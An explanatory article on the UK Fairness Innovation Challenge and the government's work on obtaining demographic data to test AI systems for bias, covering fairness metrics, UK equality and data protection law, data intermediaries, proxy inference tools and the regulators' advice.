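# The UK Fairness Innovation Challenge and government work on demographic data for testing AI

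## Why testing AI for bias requires demographic data

The Fairness Innovation Challenge was a UK government grant competition that funded new ways to find and reduce bias in artificial intelligence (AI) systems. It opened in 2023 and ended in March 2025, and it grew out of several years of government work on the lack of demographic data, meaning facts about personal traits such as age, sex, ethnicity, disability or social class. To check whether a system treats women differently from men, or one ethnic group differently from another, an organisation has to know who belongs to which group, and most organisations do not hold that information.

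Much of the early work came from the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), an expert committee that the government set up in 2018 to advise it on data and AI. The CDEI later joined the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), and on 6 February 2024 it changed its name to the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit. In January 2025 DSIT split the unit among the Government Digital Service, the AI Opportunities Unit and a digital inclusion team, as the unit explained in its last blog post, *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025). In July 2026 the government announced in its *Machinery of government changes fact sheet* (2026) that it would redistribute DSIT's functions among other departments.

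### Measuring bias in a screening tool

Suppose an employer uses a tool to screen 1,000 job applicants, 500 women and 500 men, and that 200 people in each group are qualified for the job. The tool shortlists 100 women, of whom 90 are qualified, and 150 men, of whom 120 are qualified. A fairness metric is a number that compares how a system treats two or more groups. Four common ones give these results:

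| Metric | What it compares | Women | Men | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity difference | Share of all applicants shortlisted, by subtraction | 20% | 30% | Gap of 10 points |
| Disparate impact ratio | Share of all applicants shortlisted, by division | 20% | 30% | 0.67 |
| Equal opportunity | Share of qualified applicants shortlisted | 45% | 60% | Gap of 15 points |
| Equalised odds | Share of qualified applicants shortlisted, and share of unqualified applicants shortlisted | 45% and 3.3% | 60% and 10% | Gaps of 15 and 6.7 points |

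A tool that treated the groups alike would score zero on every gap and 1 on the ratio. Under official US guidance, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign of discrimination, known as the four-fifths rule. The CDEI reported in its *Review into bias in algorithmic decision-making* (2020) that many suppliers of recruitment software had adopted this threshold. It warned that the rule is not part of UK law and does not show whether a system discriminates under that law.

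The metrics can conflict. If only 100 of the 500 women were qualified, a tool that shortlisted every qualified applicant and nobody else would satisfy equalised odds, yet it would shortlist 40% of the men and 20% of the women. Such a conflict led to a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores American defendants on their likelihood of reoffending. Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at roughly the same rate. But among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were about twice as likely as white people to have received a medium or high score. When the underlying rates differ between groups, no adjustment to an imperfect tool can remove both disparities, so someone has to decide which kind of equality matters in each case.

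Whichever metric the employer picks, it needs to know each applicant's sex. Without that column it can still count 250 people shortlisted out of 1,000, and 210 out of the 400 who were qualified. A tool that shortlisted 125 women and 125 men, with 105 qualified people in each group, would produce exactly the same totals. No calculation on the remaining columns alone will tell the employer which of these two tools it has bought. (Equal opportunity and equalised odds also call for a reliable record of who was qualified, which is often hard to come by for people the employer turned away.)

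Deleting the column for sex does not stop the tool from discriminating either, because other data in the file correlate with sex. For example, if women in the applicant pool have taken more career breaks, a tool that rewards unbroken service will give them lower scores without processing their sex. Names can similarly correlate with ethnicity. In 1988 the Commission for Racial Equality found a British medical school guilty of discrimination over a program that helped choose which applicants to interview. The program was biased against women and people with non-European names. The school had designed it to match its human admissions decisions, which it did with 90–95% accuracy. The CDEI thought nobody would have demonstrated the admissions officers' own bias without the program to examine.

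Car insurance is a more recent example. After the European Court of Justice barred insurers from charging men and women different prices based on their sex, UK firms turned to occupation, car model, engine size and recorded driving behaviour. Men still paid significantly more than women in 2020. Some of those factors are clearly relevant to the cost of claims, and the courts had not settled when pricing by risk becomes discrimination by proxy. But a firm that does not know its customers' sex cannot check whether men and women pay different prices.

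### What the law protects

The Equality Act 2010 forbids discrimination in employment, services and public functions based on nine protected characteristics: sex, race, age, disability, sexual orientation, religion or belief, gender reassignment, pregnancy and maternity, and marriage and civil partnership. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of such a characteristic. Indirect discrimination means applying the same policy to everyone when it puts people who share a characteristic at a disadvantage, unless the policy is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. An employer that hides applicants' sex from its screening tool guards against direct discrimination, but it still needs data on their sex afterwards to find out whether the tool discriminates indirectly.

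The Public Sector Equality Duty requires public bodies to consider how their work affects equality. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached this duty when it trialled live facial recognition, because the force had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The force had breached the duty even though nobody had shown that the software was biased. The CDEI took the ruling as a sign that public bodies must check for bias in advance and keep checking. The same ban on discrimination applies to private companies, but they have no equivalent duty to check for bias.

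Data protection law, chiefly the General Data Protection Regulation and the Data Protection Act 2018, governs what organisations do with information about people. Organisations must meet an extra condition to use special category data, such as ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. These categories only partly overlap with the nine protected characteristics. Age and sex are protected characteristics but not special category data, so an employer has fewer legal conditions to meet when testing a tool for sex bias than for racial bias. Trade union membership is special category data but not a protected characteristic, and social class is neither.

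### The 2020 review and its critics

The CDEI's review began with a government request in the October 2018 Budget to investigate bias in decisions made by algorithms. The CDEI studied recruitment, financial services, policing and local government. Its evidence included:

- a survey of the literature led by Michael Rovatsos of the University of Edinburgh
- an open call for evidence
- interviews with companies in recruitment and finance
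- public polling by Deltapoll
- commissioned studies of data analytics in policing and of techniques for reducing bias.

Practice varied considerably between sectors. Recruiters asked applicants for demographic data as standard and told them that their answers would not affect the decision. Financial firms generally avoided asking. One major bank held its customers' sex, age and postcode, and could test for bias by sex and age. A London company that used machine learning to predict loan repayment relied on monitoring and staff judgement, and its staff rejected or altered any variable that did not fit the pattern they expected. Insurers were reluctant to ask about ethnicity in case customers thought the answer would count against them, so they often could not tell which of their pricing factors were proxies for ethnicity. These findings come largely from interviews with firms, so they are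 better evidence of the obstacles firms perceived than of how common each obstacle was. However, other official inquiries had similar difficulties. The CDEI's *Introducing our responsible data access programme* (2022) cites the Lammy Review, on the treatment of ethnic minorities in the criminal justice system, and the Commission on Race and Ethnic Disparities.

The CDEI concluded that many more organisations, though not all, should collect data on protected characteristics. Some services do not need it, and in very small groups it may be impossible to keep people's identities private. Its main recommendation was that government and regulators should issue clear guidance on collecting and using the data, and encourage organisations to follow it. It wanted separate guidance on the Equality Act to cover how to measure bias and which techniques for correcting it are lawful, since adjusting a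 model in favour of a disadvantaged group can be unlawful positive discrimination. It also asked the Office for National Statistics to open its Secure Research Service, which gives approved researchers access to detailed population data, to a wider range of organisations that want to evaluate bias. The CDEI saw no need yet for a new regulator or new primary legislation, but said the government should consider new regulations or amendments to the Equality Act if organisations still lacked enough clarity or freedom to act despite the guidance.

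The Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW), a research organisation, thought this too cautious. IFOW's *Reviewing bias is welcome* (2020), written by one of the review's three independent advisers, supported the review's findings but argued that voluntary guidance and self-regulation had already failed and that even statutory guidance would not work. IFOW wanted an Accountability for Algorithms Act that would require organisations building or using algorithmic systems at work to assess the effects on equality and make reasonable adjustments to counter any harm they found.

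The disagreement depends on why organisations do not measure bias. Guidance should help if they misread the law, but will do little if they would rather not know. The CDEI's own evidence also includes some support for the second explanation, since it listed the fear of creating proof that past or present decisions were biased among the reasons organisations do not collect data. The CDEI acknowledged that overcoming the barriers might take "regulatory compulsion". IFOW drew on case studies of harm to workers, which support the claim that existing protection is patchy but cannot show that a new statute would have closed the gaps.

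### Barriers to collecting the data

In *Enabling responsible access to demographic data for algorithmic bias detection* (2022), the CDEI grouped the barriers as legal, ethical, organisational and practical. In *Improving responsible access to demographic data to address bias* (2023), it added the difficulty of guarding against theft and misuse.

Several organisations told the CDEI during the 2020 review that data protection law prevented them from using special category data to test for bias. They were mistaken, because the law expressly provides for equality monitoring. An organisation must still justify collecting the data, keep it out of decisions about individuals, and decide how long to hold it. Tracking a disadvantaged group's results over several years may mean holding records longer than the original service required. Companies that operate abroad can face outright prohibitions,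 as in France, where the Constitutional Council does not allow the collection of data on race or religion.

Ethical barriers include worries about privacy and surveillance, and the belief that people do not want to share demographic data. The CDEI's survey work suggested that this belief was not necessarily true of job applicants, though it might be true elsewhere. There is some evidence that people object to the use of sensitive data in decisions. In an online experiment that the CDEI ran with the Behavioural Insights Team, participants moved twice as much money, on average, away from banks that used algorithms in loan decisions when they learned that the algorithms drew on social media data or on proxies for protected characteristics. Monitoring for bias is a different use, but customers who are asked for their ethnicity have to trust the bank to use it only for that purpose.

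Managers may fear that figures revealing bias will damage the firm's reputation, or they may lack the money and expertise to analyse demographic data. Applicants are entitled to withhold the information, and those who provide it may differ from those who do not, so selection rates calculated from their answers may be misleading. Figures for small groups are also unstable. Among five applicants of one ethnicity, shortlisting one more person changes the selection rate by 20 percentage points. A file that records people's ethnicity, religion or sexual orientation can also do serious harm if someone steals it or uses it for another purpose, and an organisation can avoid that risk entirely by not creating the file.

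From 2022 the CDEI concentrated on two ways round these barriers: data intermediaries, which are third parties that hold people's demographic data and let organisations use it for bias testing on agreed terms, and proxies, which are data an organisation already has and from which it can infer a trait. The main steps from the review to the results of the Challenge were:

- November 2020: the CDEI publishes its review of bias in algorithmic decision-making.
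- June 2022: the CDEI launches a work programme on responsible access to data, with demographic data as one of its initial subjects.
- June 2023: the CDEI publishes *Enabling responsible access to demographic data to make AI systems fairer*, its report on intermediaries and proxies. On the same day, in its *Fairness Innovation Challenge call for use cases* (2023), it invites organisations to submit real fairness problems.
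- October 2023: the competition opens for applications, with a deadline of 13 December, according to Innovate UK's *Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2023). Innovate UK is the government's innovation agency.
- December 2025: DSIT publishes the results in *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2025).

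## Ways to obtain or infer demographic data

The CDEI's June 2023 report compared three ways for an organisation to find out how its AI system treats different groups. The organisation can ask people for their demographic data, work with an intermediary that holds the data, or infer the data from a proxy. The CDEI drew on a review of existing practice, a public survey by Deltapoll, a technical study by the consultancy Frazer-Nash, and four workshops with legal and ethical experts.

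### Asking people directly

The CDEI expected direct collection to remain the best option for many organisations in the short term. Hardly anyone offered a suitable intermediary service, and inference can be inaccurate and intrusive. People who are asked about their ethnicity can also describe themselves in their own terms or decline to answer, and they know that the organisation holds any information they give.

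Deltapoll's results suggest that job applicants mind being asked for demographic data less than employers might fear. In the CDEI's *Demographic Data Study*, 72% of UK adults said they had filled in a form asking for demographic information when applying for a job. 77% said they would not be concerned about doing so, and 17% said they would be. These figures are weak evidence of how people would respond to banks and insurers, which rarely ask. A bank that wants to start now also has to ask its existing customers, many of whom may ignore the request.

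### Data intermediaries

An intermediary would spare people from answering the same questions for every employer, bank and insurer. The CDEI outlined the idea in 2022 without settling on one design. Applied to an employer's screening tool, it could work like this:

1. A person gives their demographic data once to a third party, or keeps it in a personal data store under their own control.
2. The person allows certain organisations to use the data for bias testing.
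3. The employer sends the intermediary a list of applicants, marking those the tool shortlisted.
4. The intermediary matches the list to its own records and calculates the selection rate for each group.
5. The employer receives the rates, such as 20% for women and 30% for men, but not the sex of any individual.

In other versions, the intermediary passes individual records to the employer, with or without names. Sending back only selection rates protects applicants better, but the intermediary still has to withhold some results. For example, if an employer shortlisted one person and then learned that the selection rate for Muslim applicants was above zero, it would know that person's religion.

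Veale and Binns (2017), in *Fairer machine learning in the real world*, had already looked for ways to reduce discrimination without organisations collecting sensitive data themselves. One of their proposals, as Privacy International's *Three approaches to mitigating hidden bias in machine learning* summarises it, was for trusted third parties to store the data needed to discover discrimination and to build fairness constraints into models. Another was for organisations to use collaborative online platforms to share what they knew about bias.

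The CDEI nevertheless found hardly any intermediaries of this kind. It thought that unclear demand and the risks of handling demographic data made it difficult to be the first. An intermediary would also need many people to register. If 5% of the population had registered, an employer with 1,000 applicants could expect about 50 matches, too few for stable selection rates. But organisations have little reason to pay for such a service until many people have registered, and people have little reason to register until organisations use it.

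The US has had a working scheme with some of these features. Meta (2021) announced that some Instagram users would see a survey asking for their race or ethnicity. The polling company YouGov administered it, and three universities and the technology company Oasis Labs were "third-party data facilitators". According to Meta's *Assessing fairness of our products while protecting people's privacy*, the scheme drew on secure multi-party computation, in which several parties calculate a total without seeing the individual answers. In a simple version, software splits each answer into random-looking numbers that add up to it, so a 1 (for "yes") might become 57, −80 and 24. Each party receives one number per person and adds up the numbers it receives. The parties' totals then add up to the number of people who said yes. Meta said it would not use individual answers in its advertising system. But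 the scheme served one company, so it did not test whether people would register once and share their data with many companies.

In the UK the market has developed slowly since 2023. The UK government's *Data intermediaries* (2025), a call for evidence, described many types of intermediary as still theoretical. It drew 59 full responses, from which the UK government identified three main obstacles: people do not know their data rights, companies make it slow and burdensome for third parties to request data, and the law does not clearly let people delegate all their rights to an intermediary. The UK government's *Empowering people through data intermediaries* (2026), a consultation, still called the sector "nascent". The options included:

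- amending data protection law so that people can clearly delegate their rights
- a register or licensing scheme for intermediaries
- requiring the most powerful digital companies to provide standard channels for transferring data.

The UK government opened the consultation in June 2026 and extended it in August.

These proposals would do little for bias testing on their own. They concern people's right to obtain data a company already holds and move it elsewhere, whereas a bias-testing intermediary has to hold data the company lacks and persuade the company to share its decisions. None of the consultation's examples does this. Worker Info Exchange perhaps comes closest in purpose, since it requests gig workers' data on their behalf so they can challenge unfair automated decisions.

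The campaign group medConfidential (2026) objected that the NHS has had information intermediaries for more than 30 years without new legislation. It argued that intermediaries that must make a profit eventually allow uses that others do not, which "becomes a race to the bottom". That is a reason to prefer a university or public body as the intermediary, though it would still need funding.

### Proxies

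Using proxies to infer demographic data does not require a new institution. For example, a company can estimate its customers' genders from their names with moderate accuracy, and then estimate whether men and women pay different prices.

A well-known American method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, estimates race from surname and address. Suppose half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white, and a neighbourhood is home to 0.4% of the country's Black population and 0.1% of its white population. Among people with that surname, Black people are then four times as likely as white people to live there, so a resident with that surname has an 80% chance of being Black. The calculation assumes that surname and neighbourhood are unrelated among people of the same race.

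The CDEI argued that organisations should consider inferring demographic data for bias monitoring only in certain circumstances, and gave three:

- **The proxy identifies the bias more accurately than the real characteristic would.** A recruiter who rejects people with foreign-sounding names is reacting to the ethnicity that a name suggests, which may not be the applicant's own.
- **The inferences are about groups so large that nobody is identifiable.** An insurer could compare its average prices in areas with different ethnic compositions. But the areas may also differ in crime or traffic, so a difference in price is weak evidence of ethnic bias.
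- **No realistic better alternative exists.** This is hard to judge for a company that has never asked its customers for the data.

Data protection law still applies to inferred data.

### What the public preferred

Deltapoll surveyed 4,046 UK adults between 12 December 2022 and 3 January 2023. About 65% said they would be comfortable sharing demographic information with a third party to help organisations check their services for fairness, and 10% said they would be uncomfortable. Only 36% were comfortable with an organisation using information it already held to predict their characteristics for the same purpose, and 23% were uncomfortable.

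The survey also included two experiments in which respondents chose between two scenarios, five times about third parties and three times about inference. Deltapoll varied the details of each scenario at random to estimate how much each detail changed the chance that people would choose a scenario. It left out "don't know" answers, which 18% of respondents gave in the experiment on third parties and 24% in the one on inference.

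In the third-party experiment, testing an NHS hospital's diagnostic tool raised a scenario's chance of being chosen by 13.2 percentage points compared with testing a car insurer's prices. Testing how an employer reviewed CVs raised it by 5.8 points. People were less willing to share their sexuality (by 9.7 points), socio-economic status (6.2) and disability status (5.1) than their ethnicity. Respondents whose health greatly limited their daily activities were more positive than others about sharing their disability status.

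Respondents preferred every other recipient to a large technology company. Deltapoll describes consumer rights organisations as the favourite, but in its table the national statistics agency ranks first, with an effect of 13.1 points against 10.3 for consumer bodies. Universities, regulators and charities also rank above consumer bodies. The standard errors are nearly two points, so the survey cannot reliably rank these five. A private database on the respondent's own phone or computer scored lower, at 5.4 points, even though respondents strongly preferred to make the decisions about their data themselves. They seem to want control over their data without necessarily having to store it.

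In the inference experiment, the source of the data had the largest effect. Compared with using a postcode, using a photograph of the person's face lowered a scenario's chance of being chosen by 25.7 percentage points, social media use by 18.4 and a full name by 7.8. Postcodes were therefore the most acceptable proxy, but they are nearly useless for some tests. A company testing for sex bias would do far better with names, because men and women live in much the same postcodes.

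Respondents were only 2.8 percentage points more likely to choose a scenario when the inference was about groups than when it could identify them, and the difference was not statistically significant. The survey therefore does not show that people find group-level inference more acceptable, so the CDEI's advice to use it has to rest on the privacy it protects. Respondents did want to know about the inference. They were 8.7 points less likely to choose scenarios in which the organisation told nobody than those in which it informed people privately.

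All of these were choices between hypothetical scenarios, so they show which arrangements people prefer but not how many would give their data to a real service.

### How well proxies detect bias

Frazer-Nash assessed whether existing inference tools would work in the UK. *Algorithmic Bias* (LeClair, Parker and Young, 2023) examined six of them and rejected many others as too specific to the US, including Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, whose ethnic categories do not match the British population.

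| Tool | What it infers, and from what | "Minimum detectable bias" | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnicolr | Ethnicity from names | 27% | 79.9 |
| Social media model | Age and gender from Twitter profiles | 10% (gender) | 76.9 |
| Neural network | Age and gender from photographs of faces | 22.5% (gender) | 67.7 |
| Namsor | Gender, ethnicity and country of origin from names | 2% (gender), 29% (origin) | 61.4 |
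| Gender API | Mainly gender, from names or email addresses | 1.8% (gender) | 55.6 |
| Wiki-Gendersort | Gender from first names | 6.6% (gender) | 55.1 |

The consultants compared eight criteria in pairs to set each one's weight in the overall scores. Accuracy, transparency and sustainability (whether a tool will keep working as the population changes) each received about 22% of the total weight, while cost and ease of use received much less.

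Ethnicolr came first despite having the lowest accuracy score of the six, because it received full marks for transparency and sustainability. It also had a harder task, since it sorts people into several ethnic groups, while the others were scored on gender, usually as a choice of two. But nobody had tested it on UK data. Individual judgements can also change the ranking. The consultants called Wiki-Gendersort "completely transparent" but gave it half marks for transparency, and full marks would have moved it from last place to fourth. They advised users to change the weights to suit their own needs.

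Frazer-Nash took its accuracy figures from published work because its brief did not include new tests. Some developers had tested their own tools, and most tests used different data. One review found much lower accuracy for Chinese names written in the Latin alphabet, which is a serious weakness in a tool for detecting bias against minorities. LeClair and colleagues recommended independent testing on data close to the intended use.

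They defined "minimum detectable bias" as one minus the tool's accuracy, reasoning that a tool that is right 75% of the time could miss any bias below 25%. They offered this as a cautious first estimate, but it does not measure the smallest bias that the tool can detect.

Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply to an employer, which shortlists 60% of the men and 40% of the women, and a tool guesses sex wrongly for a random 25% of each group. The people it labels as men are 75% men and 25% women, so their selection rate is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55%. The rate for people it labels as women is 45%. The measured gap is therefore 10 points, half the true gap of 20. With 1,000 people under each label, chance alone would produce a gap above 4.4 points only about one time in 20, so the employer would very probably notice the disparity. If it knew the error rate, it could calculate the true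 gap by dividing the measured one by 1 − 2 × 0.25, or 0.5.

Labelling errors hide more of the gap when a group is small. If 50 of 1,000 applicants belong to an ethnic minority, a tool that mislabels 10% of each group correctly labels 45 of the minority applicants but also labels 95 of the 950 majority applicants as minority. Only about a third of the people with the minority label belong there. If the true selection rates are 40% for the minority and 60% for the majority, the measured gap is about 6 points rather than the true 20. More of the gap disappears than in the example with men and women, even though the "minimum detectable bias" is much better here, at 10% rather than 25%.

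Both calculations assume that the tool's mistakes are unrelated to who gets shortlisted. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, noted that methods that infer race from surname and location tend to exaggerate disparities in practice, and worked out when this happens. Suppose a lender approves 40% of applicants in one district and 60% in another, whatever their ethnicity. Two ethnic groups are the same size, with 75% of one living in the first district and 75% of the other in the second. The groups' true approval rates are 45% and 55%, a gap of 10 points. A lender that guesses ethnicity from district will be wrong 25% of the time, as in the example with men and women, but here the error doubles the measured gap to 20 points instead of halving it.

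Chen and colleagues proposed using probabilities instead of firm labels, so that each resident of a district counts as 75% one group and 25% the other. In the lending example, this gives the right answer, 10 points. For the employer's shortlist of men and women, however, it would give a gap of 5 points when the true gap is 20. The method is biased whenever people with the same proxy value but from different groups receive different outcomes. An organisation cannot rule that out from the proxy alone, so it needs at least a sample of people whose group it knows.

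Later work tries to avoid the need to label individuals accurately. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) uses quantification, which estimates how many people in a set belong to a group without needing to know which ones. In the shortlisting example, the tool would label 55% of the shortlisted people as men. Given its 25% error rate, a standard correction gives (55 − 25) ÷ (75 − 25), or 60%, which is the true share. But this too works only if the error rates are known and are the same for shortlisted and rejected applicants.

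### Objections to inferring and collecting

Luc Rocher of the Oxford Internet Institute gave evidence on proxies at a CDEI workshop in November 2022. Rocher (2022), in *Misinterpretation, privacy and data protection challenges*, pointed out that a method that infers gender from first names can be 98% accurate across the UK population and 0% accurate for non-binary people. Statistical correction cannot fix this when a tool never labels anyone as non-binary, because there are no such labels to correct.

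Rocher also disputed that inferring demographic data is automatically better for privacy than asking for it. An organisation that infers people's religion creates a new sensitive record, and removing the names may not make it safe. In 2016 journalists identified politicians in a supposedly anonymous set of browsing histories from three million Germans, and found medical information and sexual preferences. Researchers re-identified Australian medical records within weeks of their release. When the CDEI asked whether newer techniques such as synthetic data could solve the problem, Rocher answered that no known method protects privacy perfectly while keeping the data useful. LeClair and colleagues were more optimistic, and thought that privacy techniques could make a violation much less likely. The two positions are compatible, but an organisation that uses these techniques still has to decide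 how much risk to accept on other people's behalf.

Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups, has questioned the drive to gather more demographic data. Two of its researchers, Andrus and Villeneuve (2022), rejected the idea that good enough techniques and enough data can overcome discrimination. They argued that fairness methods largely ignore who governs the data and how sorting people into categories can itself be oppressive. Collecting the data can expand surveillance in the name of fairness and let the organisation being tested define what counts as unfair.

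Many legal scholars take the opposite view, and *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (2020) cites several who want regulation to provide for collecting demographic data so that auditors can look for bias. Without any data, people who suspect discrimination have little evidence to show a court or regulator. Andrus and Villeneuve's argument is strongest against organisations that collect the data but don't act on what they find.

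The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Navigating Demographic Measurement for Fairness and Equity* (2024) covers methods ranging from direct access to demographic data to approaches that do not expand collection. Partnership on AI's *Participatory and Inclusive Demographic Data Guidelines* (2025) assumes that organisations will measure fairness, and aims to make this work benefit marginalised groups by involving them in it. Organisations may have to show people why such involvement helps. In Deltapoll's experiment, a scenario was 3.3 points less popular when a group of ordinary citizens was in charge of the data than when the organisation being tested made the decisions.

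## How the Challenge was run and what the regulators advised

The CDEI's 2023 report compared ways of obtaining demographic data, mostly without testing them. Through the Challenge, the CDEI offered to pay organisations to try out fairness methods on real AI systems. Two regulators agreed to advise these organisations: the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), which enforces equality law in Great Britain.

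### Rules, money and selection

When the CDEI called for use cases in June 2023, it wanted help with three problems: obtaining demographic data, choosing statistical measures of bias that are meaningful in a particular setting, and correcting bias in ways that are ethical and legal in the UK. The third problem partly concerned the tools on the market. DSIT noted in *New innovation challenge launched to tackle bias in AI systems* (2023) that many bias audit tools came from the United States and often did not fit UK law.

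Innovate UK opened the competition on 16 October 2023 and closed it on 13 December. Applicants could work on a set healthcare case, reducing bias in CogStack Foresight, a model that predicts patients' future diagnoses from their health records. They could instead propose a system of their own, as long as they were open about its model, its data and the risks to fairness. Each grant covered all of a project's costs, up to £130,000. DSIT planned to fund up to three projects from a budget of £400,000.

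Every project had to take a socio-technical approach, which means examining the people and institutions around an AI system as well as its data and code. For a recruitment tool, this could include studying how recruiters respond to its scores. Innovate UK also required each project to cover at least two of four stages:

- accessing demographic data
- detecting bias
- reducing bias
- monitoring and evaluating the system over time.

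An applicant could therefore submit a proposal that did not address access to demographic data, the problem the CDEI listed first. Winners had to publish a white paper on their solution and release either the code for any tool they developed or a description of it.

Independent assessors from industry and academia scored the applications. According to Innovate UK's *Fairness Innovation Challenge Applicant Briefing* (2023), the approach and its wider impacts each counted for 20% of the score. The team, project management, risks, value for money and the need for the project each counted for 12%. Innovate UK then moderated the scores and could remove outliers.

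The Open University reported that the competition received 75 submissions, of which four won funding:

- The Open University, for work on AI that predicts which students need support
- the Alan Turing Institute, for work on language models in finance
- King's College London, for work on Foresight
- Coefficient Systems, for work on CV screening, with Bays Consulting.

The grants totalled more than £465,000. The Open University received £103,911, according to its announcement, *£100k grant for OU's AI fairness project*. Coefficient and Bays received £100,000, according to ACE (2024), a Home Office unit that works with technology suppliers. The other two winners must therefore have received close to the maximum. King's used the healthcare grant to investigate Foresight, a model it had helped to develop. NIHR Maudsley BRC's *King's College London announced winner of the Government's AI Fairness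 Innovation Challenge* (2024) names a hospital and a non-university partner, OpenClinical, as external collaborators.

The CDEI designed and funded the competition. Innovate UK handled the applications and paid the grants in quarterly instalments, after the winners had reported their costs. The ICO and the EHRC advised the winners on the law and intended to use what they learned in their own guidance. The projects had to start by 1 May 2024 and finish by 31 March 2025.

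### Using special category data to test for bias

An organisation needs a lawful basis to use any personal data, and an additional condition to use special category data. The ICO acknowledges in its current guidance, *What about fairness, bias and discrimination?*, that none of these conditions is specifically about testing AI for discrimination, so an organisation has to find one that fits its circumstances. It could ask people for explicit consent. A university researcher who labels faces by ethnicity to test facial recognition could use the condition for research.

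The equality-monitoring condition in Schedule 1 of the Data Protection Act 2018 is the closest fit for most employers and service providers. It allows organisations to use special category data when they need it to check whether groups have equal opportunities or receive equal treatment, in order to promote or maintain that equality. The ICO gives the example of an employer that suspects its CV-scoring tool gives lower scores to applicants of certain religions, because the tool relies on past occupations from which those groups were once excluded. The employer may ask a sample of applicants for their religion and compare their scores.

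The condition has four main limits:

- It covers only ethnicity, religious or philosophical belief, health and sexual orientation. To test for bias against trade union members, an employer would need another condition.
- The organisation cannot use the data to make decisions about a particular person.
- It cannot use the data in a way that is likely to cause someone substantial damage or distress.
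- If a person objects in writing, it must stop using their data within a reasonable period.

Under the rule on individual decisions, an organisation may be allowed to use data to find a bias but not to correct it. For example, an employer might find that its tool underrates disabled applicants because it ignores how a disability has affected their work history. The ICO accepts that giving the tool each applicant's disability status may work better than hiding it. But if the tool's output has a significant effect on applicants, the employer needs their explicit consent or a different public interest condition. Retraining the tool on more varied data avoids this problem because it involves no decision about an individual.

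Some data is more sensitive than it looks. Information about disability, pregnancy or gender reassignment can count as health data, and a record that someone is in a civil partnership may indirectly reveal their sexual orientation. Organisations that want to reuse data they collected for another purpose must also check that the new purpose is compatible with the old one, and if they relied on consent, they must ask for it again.

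### When inferred data is special category data

An organisation that sets out to infer someone's ethnicity or religion is using special category data, even if its guess is wrong. A lender that guesses its customers' ethnicity from their names therefore needs an additional condition, just as it would if it asked them directly, but a lender that guesses only their sex does not.

A model can also infer these traits without anyone intending it to. If a CV-scoring tool learns a combination of features that reveals applicants' ethnicity clearly enough, its owner may be using special category data without knowing it, and may not be able to tell from the tool's inputs and outputs. The ICO advises organisations to assess this risk in advance and monitor it, and suggests that those in doubt identify a suitable condition for processing such data as a precaution.

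The ICO has since been stricter about proxies than the CDEI was in 2023. After auditing companies that supply AI recruitment tools, the ICO concluded in *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) that inferred data "will not be adequate and accurate enough" to monitor for bias, and so does not comply with the law. Some of the companies had been predicting candidates' gender and ethnicity from their names, often without a lawful basis or the candidates' knowledge. The ICO (2024) told them to collect accurate information from candidates instead.

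This is sound advice for recruiters, who can easily ask. But it is too strong as a general statement about accuracy, because an organisation that has true answers from a sample of people can sometimes correct for a tool's errors. The ICO was writing about recruitment, so it is not entirely clear whether a bank or insurer that has never asked its customers their ethnicity may still use a proxy under the CDEI's conditions.

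### Correcting bias without discriminating

The employer in the earlier example shortlisted 100 of 500 women and 150 of 500 men. Suppose the pass mark is 70, and the employer lowers it to 65 for women so that 150 of them get through. This removes the gap, but a man who scores 68 is now rejected when a woman with the same score would pass. That is direct sex discrimination under the Equality Act 2010, which protects men as well as women, and the employer cannot justify it as a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

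The Act does allow some positive action. In certain circumstances an employer can choose a candidate from a disadvantaged or under-represented group over another who is equally qualified, but not as a blanket policy. Employers can also treat disabled people more favourably than non-disabled people, so adjusting a tool to help disabled applicants carries less risk under equality law than adjusting it to help women.

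Other corrections, such as reweighing, are harder to classify. Reweighing changes how much each past record counts when developers train a model. Suppose the employer's records show that it hired 100 of 500 women and 200 of 500 men. At equal rates, it would have hired 150 of each. Reweighing counts each hired woman as 1.5 people and each hired man as 0.75, and adjusts the weights of rejected applicants to match. The finished tool then applies the same rule to everyone, without needing data on applicants' sex.

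DSIT warned in the Challenge's results that reweighing "may be interpreted as positive discrimination", but did not explain when. An employer could argue that its past decisions undervalued women and that the weights correct this. A rejected man could reply that the employer chose the weights by sex to raise women's chances. His argument is stronger if the men in the records were better qualified.

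The ICO likewise cautions that technical methods for reducing bias may conflict with equality law, and that organisations should not rely on them to comply with it. Some corrections carry less risk. If a tool is inaccurate for a minority because it was trained on too few of their records, collecting more can improve its accuracy for them without lowering the standard for anyone. An employer could also stop its tool from rewarding unbroken service if that has little to do with the job.

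### What the 2025 Act changed

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it easier for organisations to leave significant decisions entirely to software. The previous law prohibited this with narrow exceptions. Since 5 February 2026 (Erskine-Fox, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*), organisations have been able to do it more widely if they tell people about the decisions and let them challenge the outcome and ask for a human to intervene. *What you need to know about the Data (Use and Access) Act* (Clifford Chance, 2025) explains that the old restrictions still apply to decisions based even partly on special category data.

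This gives employers a reason to keep special category data out of automated decisions, even when using the data would make those decisions fairer. An employer that automates its shortlisting remains under the stricter rules if it takes disability into account to protect disabled applicants, but falls under the looser ones if it ignores disability.

The Act did not create a condition for bias testing. The government lists none in its summary of the main changes, and the ICO still directs organisations to the equality-monitoring condition in its guidance. The Act clarified that scientific research can include commercial research, which may help some companies that study bias in their own systems.

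### What the regulators learned from the Challenge

Both regulators contributed reflections to the results that DSIT published in December 2025. The EHRC discussed with the four teams how bias, including human bias, could lead to unlawful discrimination. It also looked at the right to respect for private and family life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which the Human Rights Act brings into UK law. It advised developers to begin with the system's purpose and ask whether there is a clear need that only AI can meet. Their answer affects whether they can justify using sensitive data. The EHRC also pressed the teams to explain their systems in terms that people without technical training could follow.

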